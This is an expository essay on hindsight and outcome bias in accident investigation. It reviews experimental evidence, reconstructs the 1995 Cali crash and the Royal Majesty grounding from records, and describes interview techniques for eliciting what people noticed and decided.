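Professional reviewers have more knowledge and more at stake than students rating invented cases. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested 112 practicing anesthesiologists on 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case also had a second version that differed only in the outcome, with a permanent injury made temporary or a temporary one made permanent. Each reviewer saw one version of a case, did not know the purpose of the study, and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

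The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the outcome was worse. The reviewers were susceptible despite their expertise, and the effect was large enough to change the verdict in many cases. Some of it may still have been reasonable inference, because a case summary leaves out a good deal, and a reviewer might take permanent harm as a sign that the trouble lasted longer or was more obvious than the summary indicated.

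The cases came from an American Society of Anesthesiologists study of malpractice claims. The project also had pairs of reviewers judge the same claims independently, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Jeffrey Cooper, 1992), a report on a meeting where Cheney presented the work. Agreement was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary. Cheney thought agreement on permanent injuries might look better simply because reviewers tended to condemn the care in those cases. If so, agreement between experts is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias.

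Courts make much the same judgment when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied this with slide shows loosely based on a real case in Buffalo, New York. One group heard experts testify and considered whether a city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter, in case of high water. A second group saw the same experts give the same testimony at a trial held after ice had destroyed the bridge. A third group also saw the trial, but at the end the judge warned them how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of an event once you know it has happened, according to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023).

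Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24 percent of the first group said the city should hire the tenders. In the two groups that knew about the accident, 56.9 percent said it should have done so, and they also gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of a flood. The first group was advising the city while the other two were judging a lawsuit, and this difference in role may account for part of the gap. Even so, a city that followed the majority view before the winter would not have hired the tenders, and most people judging it afterwards would have said it should have.

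### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that hindsight bias is small to moderate on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment people gave. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 percent of those who don't know it do. The earlier correlation converts to a *d* of about 0.35, which is close to the later result.

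Both reviews found larger effects for "almanac" questions (those about facts such as the distance between two cities) than for other material. Real events and case histories, which are more like accidents, therefore probably produce a somewhat smaller bias than the overall average.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not, with a *d* of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), had the same unusual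 focus on depressive symptoms and reported its result in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment on whether people who learn a scientific result expect it to recur. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records an effect size of *d* = 0.40 among 608 people. The evidence as a whole shows that hindsight bias exists, but it doesn't show that any single story, especially the Gurkha war, reliably demonstrates the bias.

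Outcome bias was considerably larger in the heart surgery replication, where *d* was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. Those figures come from one story, which Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge may have been especially effective. Still, if the pattern holds more generally, a bad outcome can affect an investigator's verdict on people's decisions even after the investigator has corrected the timeline for what those people could have foreseen.

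### When hindsight is sound learning

Critics of this research can reply that a sensible person should change their mind after an accident, because the accident is evidence that such an event was more likely than people thought. Fischhoff accepted this for his first experiment. He imagined a judge who had seen four wars exactly like the Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they won a fifth, the judge would be right to raise the estimated probability of a Gurkha victory above 50 percent.

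A simple example shows how much a single accident can teach. Suppose that a plant uses a relief valve that may have a design flaw. A flawed design sticks in 10 percent of years and a sound one in 1 percent, and engineers reasonably believe there is a 20 percent chance that theirs is flawed. Their estimate of the yearly risk is then

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%.

Now the valve sticks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the design is flawed becomes

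(0.20 × 10%) / 2.8% ≈ 71%,

and the estimated risk for another year with the same design becomes

0.71 × 10% + 0.29 × 1% ≈ 7.4%.

The engineers should now treat the valve as more than twice as dangerous as before, and should probably replace it. This is not biased, but it would be biased for an investigator to say that the engineers should have put the risk at 7.4 percent beforehand, because 2.8 percent was the right estimate given what they knew. It would also be biased to conclude that the risk had been 50 percent all along, because one failure does not justify that conclusion. If long testing had already established that the design was sound, a single failure should hardly change the estimate.

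An outcome can also be evidence about what people did. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 crews skip a safety check, and that accidents happen to 5 percent of the crews that skip it and 1 percent of those that don't. That makes five accidents among the first group and nine among the other 900 crews. If an investigator knows only that a crew had an accident, the chance that it skipped the check is 5 in 14, or about 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for all crews. Suspicion is reasonable, though most crews that have accidents did the check. Once the investigator learns from the log that this crew did the check, the accident is no longer a reason to suspect otherwise.

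Baron and Hershey make the same distinction in general terms. Outcomes are useful when the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive, but not when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew.

Legal scholars disagree about how far courts should go with this kind of inference. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for never systematically considering outcomes as evidence of the earlier risk or of the quality of a decision. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, examines how people's incentives change when a court is unsure how careful they were. If the available precautions are not very effective, this uncertainty already pushes people to take too much care, and counting the accident as evidence of fault makes the problem worse, even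 if the inference is sound.

The defense could account for much of Fischhoff's first experiment and some of the anesthesiologists' ratings. It can't explain why students failed to answer as if they did not know the ending, or why they attributed their own view to people who had never heard the ending. It also doesn't apply to the roulette wheel.

The same process may nevertheless both help people learn and distort their memory of what they thought before. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2025 preprint, describes work by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which people estimated values for various objects and then learned some of the true values. Those who learned the values of other objects of the same kind also misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth, and this bias occurred alongside better estimates for new objects.

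Roese and Vohs argue that whether hindsight is a bias depends on how people use what they have learned. In one of their examples, a patient sues a physician for missing a tumor on an X-ray that looks normal. A second physician, who has a later X-ray that plainly shows the tumor, testifies that the first should have seen it. A doctor should use the later X-ray to treat the patient now, but not to judge what could have been seen on the earlier one. Similarly, an accident investigator can use everything learned since the accident to recommend repairs, but not to decide what the crew should have noticed.

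### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't reliably reduce it. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome lowered the average effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the judge's caution did not prevent the bias in the mock jurors. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. A line in an investigation manual telling staff to beware of hindsight is therefore unlikely to help much.

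Experience does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people with more expertise, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

Listing reasons for other outcomes has worked better at reducing hindsight bias. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who had to give a reason why each candidate diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The exercise directs attention to facts that are easy to overlook once the outcome is known. An investigator of the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, could write down why a hot drain pipe might have meant an ordinary leaking valve.

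In several experiments, people who listed two ways that things could have gone differently showed less hindsight bias than people who had to list ten. Thinking of ten is hard, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend listing no more than two or three.

They also call the method consistently effective, which seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, where studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects. This may be because the meta-analysis grouped all remedies together, so useless ones could have hidden a useful one. Either way, the method only partly reduces the bias, so an investigator who has listed alternatives may still be affected by it.

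Hiding the outcome is the surest remedy, because people can't be influenced by something they don't know. In the bridge study, support for the precaution was 33 points lower among people who had not heard about an accident, which gives some idea of the possible gain. The size of the gain in medical review is less clear. Caplan and colleagues compared bad outcomes with worse ones, and Baron and Hershey compared successes with failures. Neither study had a group that rated the same cases without being told the outcome, so we can't tell from them whether failure makes people too harsh or success makes them too generous.

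An organization could have some people gather the evidence and others judge the decisions from a file that stops just before the outcome. The file would need careful preparation, because the writer's hindsight bias can affect the reviewers. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on how hindsight bias spreads through writing, found that biased authors produced distorted accounts, and that reading a distorted account could increase the reader's bias. A summary by someone who knows about the stuck valve will probably mention the drain pipe and leave out most of the 100 alarms. Reviewers would also guess that a case had ended badly because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Including some cases that ended harmlessly would make that guess less reliable.

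Woods, Cook and Dekker recommend the remaining approach, which is to reconstruct the situation as it looked to the people in it. There is still little direct evidence that this works. The retrospective on Fischhoff's paper says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Aiyer and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence on outcome bias from Sezer and colleagues (2016), who found that people judged decisions less by their outcomes if they first considered what the decision-makers had intended.

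## Rebuilding what a crew knew from records: the 1995 crash near Cali

In his 2002 paper on reconstructing human contributions to accidents, Dekker gives investigators a procedure for working out how a situation looked to the people in it. The procedure relies mainly on records, such as flight data and voice recordings, so investigators can use it even when nobody involved survived. Several of his examples come from American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of December 20, 1995. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board, including both pilots.

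### Five steps and the errors they guard against

1. Write down what happened, in order, in the language of the people who do the work. The list should include what people did, what the equipment did, and any moment when people's remarks or behavior changed, because a change suggests that they had just noticed something.
2. Divide the events into episodes, and explain why the account begins where it does. Any starting point has earlier causes of its own.
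3. Reconstruct how the world looked in each episode, including what the instruments displayed and how the readings were changing.
4. Work out what people were trying to do, what they knew and where their attention was. Goals often conflict, and people may not think of something they once learned in a classroom.
5. Only then describe the events in general psychological terms, and link each term to the evidence for it so that other people can check the reasoning.

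The steps require only a timestamped record, so investigators could also apply them to a ship's log or the log of an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps).

Dekker designed the procedure to prevent three errors. The first is collecting similar fragments from different moments into a pattern, such as "haste", that may not have existed at any of them. The second is offering a counterfactual as an explanation, for example that the Cali pilots could have refused a change of runway. The third is judging people against rules and cues that the investigator looked up afterwards. Dekker points out that some written rule nearly always conflicts with what people did, even on uneventful days. He also distinguishes data that were physically available from data that a busy person could have observed.

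### From the descent to the wrong beacon

Most of this account comes from the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority. Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley that runs north to south between mountains as high as 14,000 feet. Flight 965 was approaching from the north, about two hours late. The pilots expected to fly past the airport, turn around and land toward the north on runway 01, as nearly all the airline's flights to Cali did. The first officer was flying the plane and had never been to Cali. The captain, who was handling the radio, had flown there 13 times.

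At 21:34:59 the controller cleared the flight to the Cali radio beacon, south of the airport, and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a beacon about 33 nautical miles north of the airport. According to David Simmon's *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998), he meant them to fly by way of Tulua. The captain read the clearance back as "direct" to Cali, and the controller said "affirmative". When the captain entered the direct route, the flight computer removed all the points in between, including Tulua, from the map display. Boeing had developed software that kept such points on the map, but this airplane did not have it.

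About a minute later the controller asked whether the crew could use runway 19 instead, which meant landing straight ahead without flying past the airport. The captain asked the first officer, who answered that they would "have to scramble to get down" but could do it. The exchange took about four seconds. The pilots had to find and read a different chart, set up a new approach and descend much sooner than they had planned. To descend faster, the first officer extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag.

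The controller cleared the crew for the "Rozo One" arrival, a route that begins at Tulua but shares its name with Rozo, a beacon just north of the runway. The captain found the chart and remarked that the route started at Tulua. Four seconds later he asked to go direct to Rozo "and then do the Rozo arrival", which would have meant starting the route at its end. The controller again said "affirmative", then told him to report Tulua.

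One of the pilots then entered the letter R in the flight computer, because the chart gave R as Rozo's identifier. Colombia had also assigned R to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the computer's navigation data, could not store two beacons under one identifier, so it gave R to Romeo, which served the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name. The pilot chose the first beacon on the resulting list, and the autopilot turned the airplane left, toward Bogotá, while the airplane kept descending.

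The airplane flew east for about a minute. The table compares the information the pilots had during this episode with what the investigators later knew.

| What the pilots could see or hear | What the investigators knew |
|---|---|
| The chart marked the Rozo beacon with an R. | The computer could find Rozo only if a pilot typed all four letters. |
| Typing R brought up 12 beacons, with the nearest at the top. | Rozo was not on the list. The top entry, Romeo, was about 130 miles away. |
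| If a pilot had the map display on, a line ran off it toward the east-northeast. | The line led to Bogotá. No recorder stored which display either pilot had selected. |
| Tulua was missing from the route on the map. | The airplane had just passed Tulua. |
| The controller had twice answered "affirmative". | He had no radar. The request to go direct to Rozo made little sense to him, but his English was too limited to question it. |
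| It was a dark night with no moon. | High ground lay to the east of the approach route. |

Boeing told the investigators that the crew had plenty of signs of the turn. The map, if a pilot had selected it, would have shown a curved path leading away from the intended direction. The airplane was banked at about 16 degrees, and all the heading indicators were moving. Dekker uses this list as an example of data that were available but perhaps not observed. He is right that it doesn't explain why neither pilot reacted. But a line running off the map is hard to miss for anyone who looks at it, so the reconstruction needs to account for where the pilots were looking. The best evidence of that is their conversation. In about the half minute before the controller's next call, they confirmed their new altitude, and the captain was tuning radios and reading figures for the approach. Those tasks would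 have taken his eyes off the map, though nobody can say for how long.

### Two and a half minutes of confusion

At 21:38:39 the controller asked for the flight's distance from Cali, and ten seconds later the first officer asked, "where are we". Nothing either pilot had said before then suggests that they had noticed the turn. According to *Boeing 757-223*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, the controller's call apparently drew the crew's attention to the map. This is the kind of change in behavior that investigators look for in Dekker's first step.

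They spent most of the next two minutes trying to find Tulua. It was behind them, and the map did not show beacons behind the airplane unless a pilot asked for them. The first officer suggested turning left, back to Tulua. The captain said no and told him to turn right, toward Cali. But the airplane was now well east of the valley route, so a direct course to the runway crossed a mountain ridge.

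At 21:40:24 the captain told the first officer, "you're in good shape now." The ground proximity alarm sounded 51 seconds later. The first officer applied full power and pulled the nose up, but neither pilot retracted the speed brakes. The airplane hit trees at about 8,900 feet, 13 seconds after the alarm began.

The fourth step is to work out the crew's goals and what they knew. One goal is clear from the recording, because the captain kept trying to bring up a beacon that the controller had told him to report passing. The crew's knowledge is harder to assess. American Airlines had taught well over 95 percent of its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew lost track of where they were, kept working with their flight computer, and flew into a mountain. The Cali pilots had probably taken that course. Dekker calls knowledge "inert" when people have it but don't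 think of it when they need it. Aeronautica Civil similarly concluded that telling crews about the hazard was not enough.

### Was the crew in a hurry?

Aeronautica Civil listed the crew's "ongoing efforts to expedite their approach and landing" as the first contributing factor. The investigators connected the late departure, the captain's worry about the flight attendants' legal rest time, his request at 21:26 to "keep the speed up in the descent", and the quick acceptance of runway 19 ten minutes later. Dekker objects that these fragments come from more than half an hour of flying and that "hurry" is a theme the investigator imposed on them.

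The cockpit transcript that Aeronautica Civil published with the report partly supports Dekker. The captain had planned the next morning's departure around arriving at about ten that night. At 21:26:51 he told the airline's Cali office that they would be there in about 25 minutes, several minutes earlier than he had planned for. He then told the passengers it was a lovely evening, agreed that the first officer might have to slow down in rough air, and offered him some nuts. These exchanges don't sound like a crew that was rushing all the way from Miami to the crash.

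Still, the rest-time discussion ended only a few minutes before the captain asked for more speed, so it is reasonable to guess that the two were connected. The time pressure after the runway change is much better established, because the first officer mentioned it himself and the new approach left the crew only a few minutes for a long list of tasks. Dekker goes too far when he calls the investigators' account of haste a set of "tautologies". The investigators' mistake was to treat a mild wish to save time and a sudden shortage of time as one continuous state of mind.

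Where an account starts also affects how important haste seems. Aeronautica Civil's list of the crew's errors begins with the acceptance of runway 19. An account could instead begin about a minute and a half earlier, before anyone had mentioned a shorter approach, when an ambiguous clearance to Cali was misunderstood and a computer deleted Tulua from the map.

### Which official findings survive

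Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes, all failures by the crew. It found that the pilots had failed to plan and carry out the approach adequately and had used the automation poorly. They had not abandoned the approach "despite numerous cues", had lacked "situational awareness" of their height, the terrain and the beacons, and had not gone back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The agency listed the deleted route points and mismatched beacon names only as contributing factors.

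The rest of the report is closer to a second story than this list is. The investigators called it logical to choose the first beacon on the flight computer's list and wrote that nobody could expect the captain to realize that Tulua was behind him. They asked the FAA for changes to flight computers, charts and training, and for displays that would show terrain.

The finding about the beacon names holds up best. Investigators recovered the flight computer's memory, which held a route through R with the coordinates of the Bogotá beacon. In a simulator, entering R and confirming it made the airplane turn toward Bogotá. The findings that the computer dropped Tulua from the route and that the crew had too little time to prepare also hold up well. All three help explain what the pilots did without requiring the investigator to know how the flight ended.

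A pilot did change course without checking it, but the official explanation is less certain. The airline required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval first. Aeronautica Civil attributed the lapse mainly to time pressure that the crew had created for themselves. Yet at 21:35:28, before anyone had mentioned runway 19, the captain told the first officer that he had put in the direct route to Cali, and the first officer thanked him. The captain seems to have been informing a colleague afterwards rather than asking for approval. This may have been how these two pilots, or many pilots, normally worked. Observations of ordinary flights could show how common the habit was. If most crews did it, breaking the rule would explain little about what was different that night.

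Dekker warns against jumping from the details of a case to a label such as "lack of situational awareness." The label does not explain the crash, because it means only that the pilots didn't know where they were, which is what needs explaining. The official report contains much of the explanation, but in other sections.

"The crew failed to abandon the approach" is a counterfactual, but a reconstruction must still explain why the pilots kept descending for more than two minutes when they knew they were confused about their position. Most likely, they did not think of the mountains as a danger at that moment. The controller had cleared them down to 5,000 feet, they could not see the terrain, and the approach chart marked high ground only with dots and numbers. Neither pilot mentioned terrain before the alarm. However, the flight plan warned that the descent passed critical terrain and that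 crews must keep strictly to the arrival route. The counterfactual is still useful for prevention, because a crew that is lost among mountains at night should stop descending.

The official account of the speed brakes shows how easily hindsight can enter a careful report. Aeronautica Civil found that the crew had few cues that the brakes were still out and that the airline's escape procedure didn't mention retracting them. In the next sentence, it wrote that the crew "should have recognized" the problem. According to an early performance study's estimate, retracting the brakes one second into the escape maneuver could have put the airplane 150 feet above the point where it first hit. But the simulators could not reproduce the flight exactly, and nobody could establish whether the airplane would have cleared the ridge.

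### A second test, on a ship

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, applied the same approach to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, and ran aground east of Nantucket 34 hours later, 17 nautical miles off course. None of the more than 1,000 passengers was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the officers had "failed to recognise" many opportunities to detect the drift.

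Within an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the compass heading and the measured speed. This estimate did not account for the easterly wind and the current pushing the ship sideways. An alarm like that of a digital wristwatch sounded for less than a second during the busiest part of the departure. From then on, the screen showed "DR" at about one-sixth the size of the position figures. The receiver was on a chart table at the back of the bridge, behind a curtain.

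The ship's autopilot was meant to catch GPS errors by comparing the GPS position with its own estimate. But the receiver sent out its dead-reckoning positions with the same label as real satellite positions, and the autopilot made its estimate from the same compass and speed data. The two positions always agreed, so no alarm sounded. When officers plotted the ship's position, they read the figures from the GPS screen, which matched what they expected.

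The officers' confidence also came from experience. The GPS had lost its signal briefly on earlier voyages, and each time the map on the radar screen had jumped around. The company moved the antenna in February, which largely cured the problem. By June the officers had learned that a steady map meant a good position. On the evening of June 10, the first officer saw a radar echo exactly where the map placed the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. The echo came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, and glare on the water kept him from checking by eye.

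This explains the first 30 hours or so better than the NTSB's phrase does, but the account of the last few hours is weaker. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the ship's master that it had been sighted. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he thought of the buoy as a position, so reporting it may have meant to him that the ship had reached that position. He may equally have had a doubt and not wanted to admit it. His report also deprived the master of a warning. Two fishing vessels tried to warn the ship by radio, and Lützhöft and Dekker offer reasons why the officer would have ignored the calls if he heard them, but they don't establish that he heard them.

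Lützhöft and Dekker agree with the NTSB that the officers relied on a single source of position, and that everyone on the bridge trusted the GPS and the radar map. They also explain why this seemed safe, and their explanation suggests that the equipment should label its estimates as estimates.

### What recordings leave out

Recorders store what people say and some of what they do, but little about what they notice. At Cali the flight data recorder did not capture what the pilots typed into the flight computer, which beacons they had tuned or which displays they were using. The investigators could not determine which pilot had selected Romeo. Aeronautica Civil wrote that this lack of data had hampered its work and recommended that the FAA consider requiring recorders to store pilots' entries. That would help, but a record of what was on a screen wouldn't show whether anyone had read it. Interviews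 can fill some of the gaps when the people involved survive.

Gaps in the records are especially hard to interpret. The voice recording covers only the last 30 minutes and 40 seconds of the flight and contains no full briefing for the approach. Aeronautica Civil said it could not determine whether the pilots had held one earlier. Simmon lists 27 errors in the Flight Safety Foundation article, counts the missing briefing among the serious ones, and attributes many of the later errors to a lack of preparation. The confusion over the charts offers some support for this, but a crew that had carefully briefed the approach to runway 01 might have been just as confused by a sudden change to runway 19.

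Investigators also disagree about what the pilots assumed. Aeronautica Civil believed that both pilots wrongly expected the controller to be able to keep them clear of terrain, as a controller with radar in the United States could have. The FAA account says only that it was unclear whether they knew he had no radar. The controller had asked for their distance several times, which he would have had less reason to do with radar, but neither pilot commented on it.

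Dekker concedes that any reconstruction remains a "fictional story", open to revision when new evidence appears. He adopts Woods's test that a good account should fit all the known data and leave no anomalies unexplained. The test can eliminate bad accounts, but two different accounts of what someone was thinking can both pass it, and the investigator may then have to report both.

American courts faced this problem when passengers' families sued the airline. The Warsaw Convention, a treaty, limited what airlines had to pay, but families could recover more if they proved willful misconduct. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that any reasonable jury would find the decision to keep descending to be willful misconduct, even on a test of what the pilots themselves had in mind. The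 U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed the ruling in *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999). According to CaseMine's legal commentary *Subjective Knowledge Requirement under Article 25 of the Warsaw Convention*, the appeals court held that passengers had to prove the airline knew that harm was likely. CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned* reported that a jury had to decide who was at fault. The captain's remark that they were "in good shape now" is evidence that he did not know how much danger they were in, though a juror could also have heard it as an attempt to reassure a worried colleague.

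## Interviewing people about what they noticed and decided

When the people involved in an accident survive, investigators can ask them about what recorders don't capture, such as which displays they looked at and what they expected to happen. Two interview techniques that psychologists developed for other purposes in the 1980s are useful here. The critical decision method draws out what experienced people noticed in a real incident and how they interpreted it. The cognitive interview helps witnesses remember more without leading them.

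### The critical decision method, pass by pass

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying how fire commanders make decisions. Researchers can't pause a fire to question its commander, and commanders are usually unwilling to think aloud during an emergency, so Klein's team asked about past fires and went through each one several times. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published the standard description of the method in 1989. *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a guide for management researchers by Brown, Power and Gore (2024), divides the interview into four passes.

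1. **Choose the incident.** The interviewer and the interviewee agree on one event in which the interviewee made decisions that affected the outcome. The interviewee tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then asks whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it ended.
2. **Build and check the timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back, after warning that the notes probably contain mistakes, and the interviewee corrects it. Together they put the events in order and mark the turning points. In one study, the interviewer asked emergency commanders which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.
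3. **Deepen each decision point.** The interviewee goes through the story again, and the interviewer stops at each turning point to ask about cues, goals, expectations and options.
4. **Ask "what if?"** The interviewer asks how the decision might have gone under other circumstances, and what a novice might have done.

The third pass takes prepared questions, or probes. The questions below come from a longer list in the guide by Brown and colleagues.

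| Topic | Sample probe | How an accident investigator could use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | "What were you looking at?" | Compare it with what the displays showed at that moment |
| Goals | "What were your specific goals or objectives?" | Look for goals that conflicted |
| Expectations | "What did you believe the consequences of your choice might be?" | Check whether later actions fit that belief |
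| Trust | "How did you know to trust the information?" | Find out how the source had performed before |
| Experience | "Were you reminded of any previous experiences?" | Look up the earlier event |
| Options | "Did you consider any other courses of action?" | Separate options the person considered from ones the investigator thought of |

The interviews are long. In the study of emergency commanders, 31 people gave over 51 hours of recorded interviews, or about an hour and 40 minutes each. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) has a template for a shorter version without the "what if" questions, in which people describe their most recent case, correct a timeline and answer a few probes.

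Interviewers ask the question about novices because experts often can't put what they know into words. They find it easier to describe something that seems obvious to them when they imagine a beginner missing it. Investigators can also use the question to find where experience was misleading. At Three Mile Island, for example, it might have revealed that the operators were used to a hot drain pipe, which could have worried a newcomer more.

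### What commanders, nurses and doctors described

*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) gives examples of what the firefighter interviews revealed. Commanders judged the heat of a fire partly from the color of the smoke. One commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard crashed into the street after its supports burned away. A log of the incident would have recorded his order without this reason.

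Klein, Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco analyzed 156 decision points described by commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. At over 80 percent of these points, the commanders recognized the situation as a familiar type and acted on that basis. They showed signs of comparing options side by side at fewer than 12 percent. When they considered several options, they often took them one at a time. A commander who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass saw that the usual rescue harness would not work, rejected a second standard device, and then thought of using a ladder belt. He imagined how that would go and gave the order.

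If experienced people often decide this way, "Why did you choose that over the alternatives?" is a risky question to ask after an accident. A cooperative witness who never compared options may describe a comparison anyway. But the evidence that people decide this way comes from the same kind of interview. A commander could have briefly considered a second option and forgotten it, and Klein and MacGregor describe their coding of the decisions as "largely inferential".

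The best-known demonstration that the method can bring out knowledge people don't volunteer comes from interviews with nurses in neonatal intensive care. These nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, but had trouble explaining how. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported on interviews with 17 experienced nurses, who first described cases in their own words and then answered the probes. The nurses gave many more specific signs in answer to the probes than in their own accounts. Of the 70 signs of infection they named, 25 did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

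The comparison with free recall is useful because each nurse described the same cases both ways, but it doesn't show how accurately each sign indicated infection. Because of hindsight bias, a nurse who knows that a baby was infected may remember the baby's color as more worrying than it seemed that day. To test the signs, researchers would have to record them before anyone knew the diagnosis and include babies who turned out to be healthy.

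Some cues also mean little alone but can suggest trouble when they occur together. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, gives the example of a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the newborns who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. An investigator who asks about each cue separately could miss how one nurse recognized the disease, or why another didn't.

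Interviews can also show how fear of blame affects decisions. In *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015) asked ten specialists, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, about a recent difficult case. One said that people dismiss a gut infection in a patient on antibiotics as a complication of the drug, but if a doctor responsibly withholds antibiotics and the patient gets worse, they ask why the doctor didn't do something. A prescription record would show that a doctor gave the drug, but not that the doctor was worried about being blamed for withholding it.

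### How far to trust the method

*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 36 studies that used the critical decision method. The method's wide use is not evidence that two interviewers would get the same account from the same person, or that two analysts would draw the same conclusions from that account.

Two teams could both follow the published method and still sort the same interview differently. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, complains that the two main publications on the method include too little about how to analyze the answers. Klein and MacGregor also report that they ran the interviews differently in different settings, because the time available and the sponsors' needs varied.

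Klein and MacGregor support the accuracy of their written accounts by reporting that interviewees were pleased with them almost every time. This shows that the researchers understood what people told them, but not that people remembered the events correctly, because someone who misremembers a fire will also approve an account that repeats the mistake.

There is better evidence that interviews of this general kind produce useful knowledge. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies on training based on cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes the critical decision method. The training had a large benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. But this doesn't show that the interviews give an accurate history of any one event, because a fire commander can misremember the details of a particular night and still teach trainees a sound lesson about smoke.

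Brown and colleagues defend the method on similar grounds. They accept that people may forget, or may invent a stronger reason for a decision afterwards, but say the method isn't meant to establish exactly what happened. That is a reasonable answer for someone studying expertise, but an accident investigator needs to know what happened, so the interview needs support from records, equipment tests or other witnesses.

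Accidents also change who takes part in the interviews and why. Klein and MacGregor found that people who were suspicious at first became proud to have someone record their expertise, and especially liked telling the stories they were proudest of. An operator whose plant has just burned down is in a very different position. *Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat* comes closer to that situation because it used the method with people whose own decisions had led to a computer security breach. The researchers reasoned that although nobody is an expert at falling for an attack, people make such mistakes while doing things they know well.

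### The cognitive interview

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman, two American psychologists, developed the cognitive interview to help police question witnesses. It is based on the ideas that people remember more when they mentally return to the original situation, and that a detail they can't recall one way may come back when they try another. The original version has four instructions.

- **Reinstate the context.** The witness pictures the place, the sounds, and their own thoughts and feelings before starting to talk.
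- **Report everything.** The witness mentions every detail, including partial memories and things that seem unimportant.
- **Change the order.** The witness tells the story backwards, or starts from the most memorable moment.
- **Change the perspective.** The witness describes what someone else who was present could have seen.

The third instruction, to tell the story backwards, could be especially useful with people who do routine work, because it makes it harder for them to fill gaps with the usual routine. An operator who checks a gauge at the start of every shift may "remember" doing so on the night of the accident because that is what always happens. The fourth instruction needs more care, since a person asked what a colleague could see may start guessing. An investigator using it should ask people to report only what they know and to say when they are unsure.

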